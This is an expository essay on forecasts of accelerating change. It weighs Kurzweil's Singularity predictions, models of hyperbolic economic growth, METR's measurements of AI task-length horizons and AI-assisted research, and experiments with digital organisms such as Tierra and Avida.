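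Kurzweil's best-known date is 2045, when he expects the "Singularity", a period of change so rapid that it transforms human life irreversibly. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the date as largely an extrapolation of computer hardware, combined with a guess about how much computation would disrupt society. On his figures, $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations per second by the mid-2040s, his estimate for all human brains together. A trillion dollars' worth of computers would then have a billion times the capacity of humanity. The date doesn't depend on the years-of-progress sum, the milestones or any assumption about the general rate of progress, but it does require computing to keep improving at the same pace for four decades.

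### Who chooses the milestones

Much of Kurzweil's milestone data came from Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster who became one of his most persistent critics. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2002) collected lists of turning points from various scientific sources and grouped their 302 entries into 28 clusters, from the Big Bang to the internet. He assumed that all 28 were equally important and defined a milestone's importance as the change it introduces multiplied by the time until the next one, so a shorter interval implies a larger change.

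An exponential curve and the bell-shaped curve of a logistic process both fitted these data well but gave very different forecasts. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, reports that the exponential curve predicted the next milestones in 2009, 2015 and 2018, and one every six days by 2022. The logistic curve predicted them in 2033, 2078 and 2146. In an update two decades after his first paper, Modis noted that the exponential curve's milestones had not appeared.

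Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, counts AI as a milestone and dates it to 2023, ten years earlier than his logistic forecast and fourteen years later than the exponential one. He argues that change is now near its peak and expects the next milestone around 2050. But on his own dates, the last four gaps between milestones were 103, 46, 46 and 28 years, so they have not yet started to lengthen, and his predicted decline depends on the shape of the curve he chose.

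Modis has a good answer to the claim that new S-curves will always replace old ones. A series of S-curves can add up to a larger S-curve with its own ceiling. The discovery of stable chemical elements, for example, came in four waves and then ended. But the larger ceiling is hard to find, and his attempts have gone badly. In 2012 he expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off at 33% of the population for some time. Use there passed that level within a few years and is now around 70%.

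Modis acknowledges weaknesses in the milestone data. One list came to him without dates, so he added them himself. Another consisted of his own guesses, and a third was a biology professor's class assignment, posted for students. Kurzweil answered the charge that he picked convenient events by combining fifteen lists, including two from Modis and others from Encyclopaedia Britannica and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and showing that the acceleration was still there.

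Combining more lists of milestones averages out individual taste, but it can't remove the compilers' shared bias toward recent events, which they know more about than distant ones. Modis reports that someone told him to add Facebook to his milestones because it was just as important as the internet, and he wondered whether people would remember either in a thousand years.

Schmidhuber developed this objection using a list of his own. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, he counted back from 2040 in lifetimes of 80 years. Modern humans began to spread from Africa 512 lifetimes back, the bow and arrow appeared at 256, agriculture at 128 and writing at 64. The halving continues down to half a lifetime, around 2000, with personal computers and the web. He then warned that he might have chosen events to fit the pattern, because he was born in 1963 and would like to see history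 converge within his lifetime.

Schmidhuber's alternative explanation is that people give roughly equal space in memory to longer and longer stretches of the past. The last 50 years might get one chapter, the 100 years before them another, and the 200 before those a third. Events remembered this way would form a straight line on Kurzweil's chart even if nothing had sped up, and the line would end at the present whenever someone drew it. He suggests that a historian in 1525 could have listed Western printing (about 1444), the European rediscovery of America 48 years later and the Reformation after another 24, and concluded that history would converge around 1540.

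This explanation seems strong enough to make the milestone chart nearly worthless as evidence of a precise law. It doesn't rule out acceleration, since agriculture spread faster than the first stone tools no matter how historians divide up the past. But Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, finds that the development of the universe slowed down for a few billion years after the Big Bang, which also counts against the idea that all evolution accelerates.

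In his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil still predicts human-level AI in 2029 and the Singularity in 2045. He describes the law mainly as a property of information technologies, where each advance makes the next easier to design. The slow improvement of motors and aircraft doesn't contradict this narrower version, but it also gives less reason to expect rapid progress in machines that must handle matter. The critical essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) objects that he still treats an exponential trend as proof that the Singularity is inevitable.

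### Population and world output

Estimates of population and economic output are a better test than lists of events, because nobody has to decide which inventions were important. Over very long periods, both have grown faster than exponentially. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted 2,000 years of population estimates with the rule

growth rate = s × x^B

where x is the population and s and B are constants. Any B above zero makes the growth hyperbolic. Their formula went to infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date evidently chosen with tongue in cheek. It has now passed, with about 8.3 billion people alive.

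The economist Michael Kremer offered an explanation in 1993, using population figures that go back a million years. More people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and more food supports more people. He tested this by comparing regions that rising seas had separated after the last ice age. By 1500 the largest, Eurasia and Africa together, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and then Tasmania. This order fits the theory, but with so few regions, other explanations could fit too.

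In 2000 Robin Hanson, another economist, modelled the same history of world output as a sequence of exponential modes (hunting, farming and industry) rather than a smoothly rising growth rate. Each mode grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. Extending the pattern suggests a further mode in which output would double in days. Hanson called this a weak suggestion, and the pattern rests on only two transitions between modes.

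Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, made the most careful attempt to fit a hyperbola. He used estimates of gross world product, the total output of the world economy, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. To von Foerster's rule he added random shocks with lasting effects, such as a plague or a lucky invention. His estimate of B was 0.55, which means that a tenfold larger economy grows about three and a half times as fast. Roodman had hoped that the randomness would make an infinite economy possible but avoidable, but in the fitted model the chance of avoiding it was about 1 in 10^69, and the median date was 2047. This date is close to Kurzweil's 2045, but Roodman used different data and the agreement may well be luck.

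He doesn't believe that output will become infinite. He concludes that an economy whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable and could either take off or collapse. He also points out that steady growth is hard to explain, because it appears in standard economic models only if the modeller assumes it.

The oldest data are very uncertain. Roodman's series begins with an estimated four million people, each assigned a subsistence income of $400. Until about 1800, the series mostly tracks population estimates, since average incomes hardly changed. He quotes one widely used source of these estimates, whose compilers said they hadn't "just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, a 2020 essay by the researcher Ben Garfinkel, argues that the early figures are too poor to distinguish continuous acceleration from a few separate jumps,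 such as the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

Roodman's own checks also suggest that growth came in jumps. When he fitted the model only to data before each date and then forecast output for that date, actual output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the forecasts, so the industrial revolution was more abrupt than the smooth curve predicts. Since 1990, output has repeatedly been low relative to the forecasts.

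The modern figures are much better, and they show the hyperbolic trend ending. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by more than half. Economic growth has held up better but has stopped accelerating. Roodman's curve implies that world output would rise by about 70% between 2019 and 2026, but it rose by 20–25%.

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) argues that one theory can explain both the long acceleration and the steady growth since. For most of history, richer societies had more children and so more potential inventors. In the demographic transition of the last two centuries, families began to have fewer children as they grew richer, which broke the feedback loop from output to population. AI could restore the loop if machines took over the work of researchers, because people can use output to build more machines.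 This is a better argument for future acceleration than the milestone chart because it includes a cause and the conditions under which that cause operates. The acceleration would also depend on AI being able to replace human labour across the economy, including in mining, construction and transport.

### Kurzweil's predictions in 2026

Many of the forecasts Kurzweil made from 2001 to 2005 have reached their predicted dates or soon will. The predictions in the table come from his 2001 essay, the Edge talk and the 2005 book.

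| Prediction | Due | Situation at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Computing and AI** | | |
| A supercomputer does 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, his estimate for a human brain | 2010 | Reached in 2012 |
| $1,000 buys the same capacity | 2023 | Short by a factor of 20 to 350 |
| Computers read documents and understand them | 2010s | Reached in the early 2020s |
| Chips become three-dimensional | 2012–2017 | True of memory, but most processors still have one layer of transistors |
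| Displays in glasses and contact lenses replace separate computers | 2010 | Has not happened |
| A computer passes the Turing test by seeming human in conversation | 2029 | Short versions passed in 2025 |
| **Brains and physical technology** | | |
| Scientists understand every region of the human brain in detail | 2025 | Has not happened |
| Self-replicating nanotechnology exists | 2026 | Does not exist |
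| Nanotechnology-based devices make almost any product from cheap materials | 2020s | Do not exist |
| Robots the size of blood cells scan the brain from its capillaries | 2030 | Do not exist |

Kurzweil's forecast of how much computing $1,000 would buy is the most direct test of his double exponential. His figure for 2023 was 20,000 trillion calculations per second. Nvidia's RTX 5080, a graphics card launched at $999 in 2025, does about 56 trillion at the usual 32-bit precision and about 900 trillion at 4-bit precision. The doubling time on his curve is also now less than eleven months, so the gap should widen unless progress in computing speeds up sharply.

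Kurzweil did much better on machine intelligence. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported that judges in five-minute text conversations picked the AI model GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. Kurzweil's own bet, which runs until 2029, is on a much stricter test with two-hour interviews. Few AI researchers took that date seriously when he chose it, but it now looks reasonable or even late.

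Kurzweil thought the most promising route to AI was to scan the brain, work out how each region functions and copy the design. Today's language models instead learned from enormous amounts of text, and complete wiring diagrams exist only for brains much smaller than ours, such as the fruit fly's. His hardware forecast was too optimistic and his route to the software was mostly wrong, yet his date for the result may turn out about right. This supports his general view that more computing would bring intelligence more than it supports the detailed calculation behind it.

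The physical predictions came largely from another extrapolation. In 2001 he wrote that technology was shrinking by a factor of 5.6 in each dimension every decade, in both electronics and mechanics. Over 25 years, that would be a factor of about 74. The spacing between neighbouring transistors on leading chips has shrunk only about sevenfold since then, from roughly 320 nanometres to a little under 50. Even the full 74-fold reduction would not have produced a working nanorobot, which also needs power, control and some way of being built. (Drexler's molecular assembler raises these problems in their hardest form.)

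Estimates of Kurzweil's accuracy depend heavily on who scores his predictions. In 2010 he judged 86% of the 147 predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, to be entirely or essentially correct. When the researcher Stuart Armstrong asked volunteers to rate the predictions for the same year, about 42% of their ratings were "true" or "weakly true". For the book's predictions about 2019, the share fell to about a quarter. *Halfway to the Singularity* plausibly attributes this decline to the longer time span, since few trends keep the same intensity for twenty years.

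## The length of tasks that AI can complete

Kurzweil's curves track how much computing a dollar buys, which is only an indirect guide to what machines can do. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, tracks ability more directly. Its "time horizon" is the length of task that an AI model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and stood at roughly an hour. By November 2026 it had reached 27 hours. This trend is now the best-known evidence that AI itself improves exponentially.

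### How METR measures a time horizon

The method has four steps, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from looking up a fact to debugging a complex system.
2. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt the tasks against the clock. The geometric mean of the successful times is the task's length.
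3. An AI agent (a model equipped with tools) attempts each task six times, working from the same instructions.
4. METR fits a curve to the agent's success rate at different task lengths and reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve in the last step is logistic, but it describes how success falls as tasks get longer, not how AI improves over time. If p is the chance of success, t the length of the task and h the horizon, then

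ln(p/(1 − p)) = β × (log₂h − log₂t)

where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Take a model with a two-hour horizon and a β of 0.6, a value chosen for illustration. It would complete about 65% of one-hour tasks, 35% of four-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, the length at which it succeeds four times out of five, would be only 24 minutes.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The even chance of success at that length is an average across tasks. METR gave the model GPT-5 a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks near that length it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the problem, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours' work by a new hire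 or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the project would probably need less time.

### The trend and the changing tasks

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. Going from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours about 20 months later takes 4.75 doublings, which is a slower rate of one every 4.2 months. Doubling every 3.6 months would have produced a horizon of about 47 hours.

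The check is rough because its two endpoints were measured on different tasks. An earlier revision of the task set shows how much this matters. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the set from 170 to 228 tasks by adding 73 and removing 15. It also corrected 53 tasks and measured many of the same models again.

| Model | Released | Horizon on old tasks | Horizon on new tasks | 95% interval on new tasks |
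|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | 1.6–6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 min | 60 min | 32–106 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 min | 121 min | 74–201 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 min | 214 min | 117–480 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 min | 320 min | 170–729 min |

The estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose 55% although the model had not changed, an increase equal to more than two months of progress at November's rate. Estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, so the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. Uncertainty in the horizons also affects the estimated doubling time. The same check gives a doubling every 3.5 months if the horizon in March 2025 was 32 minutes, and every 5.1 months if it was 106 minutes.

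Long tasks are the hardest to measure. METR had human completion times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. By early 2026 the best models were also completing nearly every task in the set, so the estimated task length at which they succeed half the time depended on a handful of failures. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. In May METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

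Time horizons differ on other sets of tasks. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses unusual machine-learning problems, puts Opus 4.6 at 38 hours, about three times METR's figure, but finds a similar doubling time of 4.8 months. *Think Fast* (2026) estimates that the horizon doubles only about once a year when models have to answer without first writing out any reasoning. Growth therefore looks exponential on several kinds of task, but neither the length of the horizon nor its doubling time carries over from one kind to another.

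### Exponential or logistic

METR fits an exponential curve because it has seen no slowdown. It rejects a logistic curve because tiny differences in the early data can lead to wildly different estimates of the ceiling. That is a fair objection to any particular estimate, but growth could still level off.

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that a plateau was just as plausible. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, the newest from November 2025. The curve's inflection point, after which growth slows, was 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

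A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. The leading models of mid-2025 had horizons of about one and a half to two and a quarter hours on the tasks that Ge and colleagues used, so an inflection point then implies a ceiling of roughly three to four and a half hours. The curve was wrong almost as soon as it appeared, because METR estimated Opus 4.5's horizon on those tasks at 4 hours 49 minutes, and later models went far beyond that.

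The fitting method helps explain why the forecast missed. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors measured in hours, so the few newest models, with horizons of hours, almost entirely determined the fit, while the years of growth from seconds to minutes had little effect. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, which gives each doubling equal weight.

Ge and colleagues' second model treats ability as the product of two technologies, the base model and the "reasoning" that companies have trained into models since late 2024, each with its own logistic curve. They prove that a product of staggered logistic curves keeps growing exponentially until the last component passes its inflection point, and then levels off. They dated the inflection to November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning. Their forecast stayed close to METR's seven-month doubling trend until July 2026 and then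 flattened. Kurzweil and Modis disagree about whether technology as a whole will level off in a similar way.

Both forecasts were already too low before they diverged. A seven-month doubling from one hour in March 2025 gives about five hours in July 2026, but METR's chart showed about 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview by May. Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show how fragile such forecasts are. They allowed for new breakthroughs that would keep growth going, but no one can predict when those will come.

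Growth faster than exponential is harder to rule out. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) found that four curves fitted the data equally well, including a plain exponential, one that keeps accelerating and one that saturates. The plain exponential reaches a horizon of 125 years between mid-2031 and late 2033, while the accelerating curve could reach it as early as mid-2028.

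*METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, estimated that horizons were growing tenfold a year and would probably return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It argued that companies had been rapidly shifting computing power into reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on tasks) and could not keep raising its share once that share was large. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, the same rate METR reported that November. The slowdown hasn't come yet, but it could still come in 2027.

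In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-analysed METR's 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They found that between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, but they see no reason why the relationship between length and difficulty should stay the same for tasks longer than those tested. If 100-hour tasks are barely harder than 30-hour ones, horizons will grow quickly without much gain in ability, and if they are far harder, progress will appear to stall.

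There is also a simple reason to expect an exponential. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) treats a task as a chain of n steps, each of which goes wrong with probability ε. The chance of completing the chain is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which equals one half when

n ≈ 0.69/ε

A model that errs on 1% of steps has a horizon of 69 steps, and one that errs on 0.1% has a horizon of about 690, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Error typically falls as a power of the computing used in training, so the horizon grows exponentially as long as that computing does. But if some errors remain however long the model is trained, the horizon has a limit.

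The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% is a low bar and that the real weakness of these systems is reliability. For 99% success, the formula gives an n of about 0.01/ε, which is 69 times shorter than for 50% and would reduce 27 hours to 24 minutes. Actual agents can notice and repair their mistakes, so the true figure may be quite different, and METR hasn't measured it because that would take many more tasks. If the formula is even roughly correct, Marcus is right about the size of the gap, but a factor of 69 is only about six doublings, so at the current rate the 99% horizon would trail the 50% one by less than two years.

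### Pretraining loss

Another measure, a language model's loss, doesn't depend on human timings. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A lower loss is better, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

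*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November by OpenAI's chief scientist, compares the company's models on a fixed sample of its own code that they had not seen in training. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. A 2026 model that scored about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. As scores fell, the typical probability the models gave the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%. These steps look small for such a change in ability, and Pachocki stresses that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which level.

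Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated from the same record, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, that loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Over roughly the same period, the time horizons METR measured rose from minutes to hours. Nearly all of that progress must have come from later training and from reasoning, neither of which shows up in pretraining loss.

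Ge and colleagues were therefore broadly right that base models had stalled, but wrong to expect the stall to last. This is some evidence for Kurzweil's view that something new takes over when one method levels off, although here the old method recovered.

The evidence for the acceleration comes from 13 models, only a few of them from after the break. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the bend may be an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out, because OpenAI's sample is small and the company changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4. The new rate can't last long in any case. A fall of 0.156 a year from 0.76 would reach zero in under five years, but some of any text is unpredictable, so the floor must be above zero. According to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, OpenAI does not know where that floor lies but expects smaller gains to bring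 larger leaps in ability as models approach it.

### Chips and algorithms

More computing power is one cause of these trends. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. The extra chips let companies train larger models, test more ideas and run more agents at once. But growth in chip supply has slowed while growth in horizons has sped up. If horizons rose in proportion to computing power, a nine-month doubling in computing power would account for only 40% of the growth METR reports.

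Better algorithms must supply much of the rest. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate that they account for 46% of the growth in horizons, with a range of 31% to 71%. Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) attributes most of the recent progress to algorithms. Most of the Claude models that the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which is less than outsiders had tended to assume. But researchers need chips to test new algorithms, so algorithmic progress would probably also slow if the supply of chips stopped growing.

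AI now does part of this research. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* recounts that METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded that in October 2026 the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR ruled out extra computing power as the explanation and guessed that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure, so outsiders can't check it.

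If better models keep shortening the time to the next model, growth will be hyperbolic for as long as this continues. One year of growth at twice the earlier speed is too little data to distinguish that from a single jump to a faster exponential. An earlier acceleration looks more like a single jump. Epoch AI found that progress on three of four measures of ability sped up at about the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, while the fourth, built from WeirdML, followed one straight line.

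### The record of forecasts

Most forecasters have expected slower progress than this. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions. The public and "superforecasters", people with strong records on other questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, and only company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had predicted that models would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they had reached 94% by September.

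People close to the work were also surprised. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration before examining Anthropic's data, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times. Even extending METR's original seven-month doubling from March 2025 gives only seven hours by November 2026, about a quarter of the actual figure.

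This record is strong evidence against predictions of an imminent plateau. But it covers a very short time, and Farmer and Lafond's work on other technologies suggests that forecast errors in either direction grow much larger over decades.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI's abilities will keep improving quickly, but in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Todd's record doesn't contradict this, since FrontierMath answers and the results of METR's tasks are both checkable.

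*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Ramez Naam, offers some evidence from inside OpenAI and Google that AI completes much shorter tasks in real work than the charts suggest. The length of tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% success also grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than it would have if METR's trend had continued. But four months is a short period, and staff may hand over harder work as models improve, which would hide some of the progress. The shorter task lengths are less surprising than the slower growth, because METR had already found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when the whole result is judged instead of being checked by automatic tests.

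### From software to physical machines

The gap is likely to be wider for machines that dig, smelt and build. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of ways its tasks differ from ordinary work: a program can score every task, no other agents are involved, few tasks require careful use of a limited resource, and mistakes seldom have serious consequences. An agent whose code fails can usually edit it and run it again, but a mining robot that breaks its only drill on an asteroid can't try again. The robot would also have to ration power and spare parts and keep clear of other robots.

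The time a task takes a person may not be the right measure of difficulty for physical work. A person can pick up an unfamiliar object in a second, but this may be harder for a robot than a calculation that would take a person all day. METR found that human completion time poorly predicted AI's success at understanding videos, and Nguyen and Fithian suggest that robotics may need a different measure.

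The curve is more relevant to designing and controlling such machines, since much of that work is software. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would pass 2,000 hours, about one person's working year, in the autumn of 2028. An agent with that horizon might write the control system for an automated mine, or find a way to make the mine's equipment with fewer imported parts.

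## Virtual life, from digital organisms to AI agents

The first programs that researchers described as virtual life were digital organisms, which copy themselves with variation inside a computer and so evolve. These programs reproduced by themselves but had no intelligence. An AI agent may be intelligent enough to design a mine, but people decide how many copies of it run.

### Tierra

The best-known world of digital organisms is Tierra, which the biologist Thomas Ray built at the University of Delaware. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) counted a system as living if it replicates itself and is capable of open-ended evolution, producing structures its creator never planned. He skipped the origin of life and wrote the first organism by hand. He wanted to set off a digital version of the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms more than 500 million years ago.

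Tierra is a simulated computer with room for about 60,000 instructions, which Ray called the "soup". His ancestor program had 80 instructions and copied itself in five steps:

1. It searched the soup for the patterns that marked its own beginning and end.
2. It subtracted one address from the other to find its length.
3. It obtained a free block of memory of that length.
4. It copied itself into the block, one instruction at a time.
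5. It executed a "divide" instruction, which gave the copy its own simulated processor, and then began another copy.

The whole process took 839 processor steps the first time and 813 each time after that. An organism could write only in its own memory, but it could read and run its neighbours' code.

A "slicer" gave each organism short turns on the real processor. When the soup was about 80% full, a "reaper" began deleting organisms, starting with the oldest and those that had made the most errors. Ray told the University of Delaware's Messenger that without the reaper, "the creatures would live forever" and leave no room for new ones. The computer also flipped bits at random. Some of these flips happened during copying, at a rate of about one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so roughly one new organism in 12 to 30 had a copying error.

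A single ancestor filled the soup with about 375 organisms after eight or nine doublings. Growth then stopped, and natural selection took over:

- **Parasites.** One flipped bit could make an organism mistake a marker in its middle for its end. It then copied only its first 45 instructions, which did not include the copying code. These short organisms reproduced by running the copying code of a neighbour.
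- **Immunity.** Some organisms with 79 instructions resisted these parasites, until a parasite with 51 instructions got round the defence.
- **Hyper-parasites.** Some hosts captured the processors of parasites that used their code, so that the parasites made copies of the host. This drove the parasites extinct.
- **Cooperation and cheating.** Organisms with 61 instructions could copy themselves only beside others like them. Cheats with 27 instructions then exploited the groups.
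- **Shorter code.** The smallest organism that could copy itself unaided had 22 instructions and needed 146 processor steps instead of 839.

One long run also produced an organism that copied three instructions instead of one on each pass through its loop, a trick human programmers use to save time. Ray had designed none of this, which shows that natural selection works in software. Within days, his software had recorded more than 29,000 different self-copying programs.

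### Why Tierra levelled off

Nearly all of these adaptations helped an organism copy itself faster or exploit another organism's copying. Memory in Tierra was uniform and processor time arrived steadily, so an organism had nothing to gain from sensing its surroundings or solving a problem. When conditions favoured small organisms, they shrank in each run to a minimum of 22, 27 or 30 instructions. When size made no difference, populations stayed near 80 instructions for a long time, then jumped to between 400 and 800 and remained there. In one run that favoured large organisms, genomes grew past 23,000 instructions, but a longer program isn't necessarily more complex. Russell Standish later measured the information content of Tierra's organisms and found no sustained growth in complexity.

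Ray hoped that a more varied environment would help. In the 1990s he proposed spreading Tierra over the internet, where computers would have more spare processor time when their owners were asleep than when they were in use. An organism that could sense conditions on other computers and move between them would have an advantage. Virtual Life's *documentation for the Tierra Simulator* (1998) credits two programmers with code for this network version. Ray kept the organisms inside simulated computers because he feared that programs evolving in real machine code could become viruses that were very hard to eradicate.

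He and his colleague Joseph Hart started the networked version with a more advanced ancestor, which had separate kinds of "cell" for sensing and for reproducing. This division of labour survived long periods of evolution, but no rapid diversification like the Cambrian explosion followed.

### Avida

A later system, Avida, rewarded organisms for doing more than copying themselves. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used it to test how a complex ability evolves. Each population began with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction ancestor that could reproduce but not perform any logic. An organism received extra processor time for performing any of nine logic functions. The simplest doubled its processor time, and the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32.

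EQU compares two 32-bit strings and marks every position where they match. The shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions. They ran each population for almost 16,000 generations, measured by the ancestor's reproduction time.

| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| All but one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
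| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

No particular simpler function was necessary for EQU to evolve, but some of them were needed as stepping stones. The populations in the last row failed even though they produced more programs, an average of about 21.5 million each versus 12.2 million when all nine functions earned rewards. In one population that Lenski and colleagues traced, the first organism to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and disabling any one of 35 of them destroyed the ability. The mutation just before the one that produced EQU more than halved its carrier's fitness, but EQU depended on it.

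Lenski and colleagues anticipated the criticism that they had biased the experiment by rewarding simpler functions. They replied that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate stages, which is a fair answer for biology. But the rewards are a problem for anyone hoping that virtual life will keep becoming more complex, because people chose which functions to reward, and there were nine of them. The final organism in the traced population could perform all nine, so it could gain no reward from evolving another.

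### Self-copying programs from random code

Ray and the Avida researchers wrote their first organisms by hand. At Google, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues tried to do without a handwritten organism in *Computational Life* (2024). They filled a soup with 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes, in a language where only ten of the 256 possible bytes were instructions. In each round, the computer joined programs in random pairs, ran each pair as a single program that could overwrite itself, and then separated the halves.

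Self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs, even though programs received no rewards. A successful replicator overwrote whatever program it met with a copy of itself.

The researchers thought that replicators arose mainly because programs modified themselves and each other. A follow-up from the same Google group, *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), casts doubt on this. The team built a detector for the first replicator, so they did not have to wait for one to take over. The interacting soup went through about 5 million programs before one appeared. Drawing bytes completely at random took 29 million, but making half of the bytes instructions cut this to 450,000, and making one especially helpful byte more common cut it to 94,000.

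Random search alone can therefore find a replicator quickly if the ingredients are right. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) recounts that the computer scientist John Koza had earlier found self-copying programs this way in another language, Lisp. A replicator still needs interaction to spread, since it does so by overwriting other programs.

How easily replicators arise also depends on the programming language. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues never saw one arise in SUBLEQ, a minimal language in which even the shortest hand-written replicators are much longer than in the languages where replicators did arise. Those languages had a built-in copying instruction, and the computer supplied the memory and power. The experiments therefore leave out the work of obtaining materials, as von Neumann did when he assumed a reservoir of finished parts.

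### Open-ended evolution

Nobody has yet built a virtual world whose organisms keep becoming more complex without an apparent limit. One possible explanation is that the experiments have been too small. The longest run of Tierra that Ray described in 1991 executed 15 billion instructions, which a modern processor can execute in seconds, while life on Earth has had billions of years and an entire planet. But some of Tierra's populations stopped changing long before their runs ended, so more computing alone may only extend the period without change.

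Organisms could also challenge one another, as Tierra's parasites and hosts did for a while, when each new defence made a new attack worthwhile. Another approach is to improve the source of variation. Sexual reproduction and gene transfer between species let natural organisms combine parts that already work, but Knierim and colleagues conclude that creating good computational versions of these processes remains an open problem.

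Language models offer a different source of variation, because they can propose sensible changes to a program instead of random ones. In 2025 Jenny Zhang and colleagues applied this in the *Darwin Gödel Machine*, a coding agent that rewrites its own code and keeps an archive of earlier versions to branch from. Its score on a set of software problems rose from 20% to 50%. However, the language model inside it never changed, and people supplied the problems, as they had supplied Avida's rewards.

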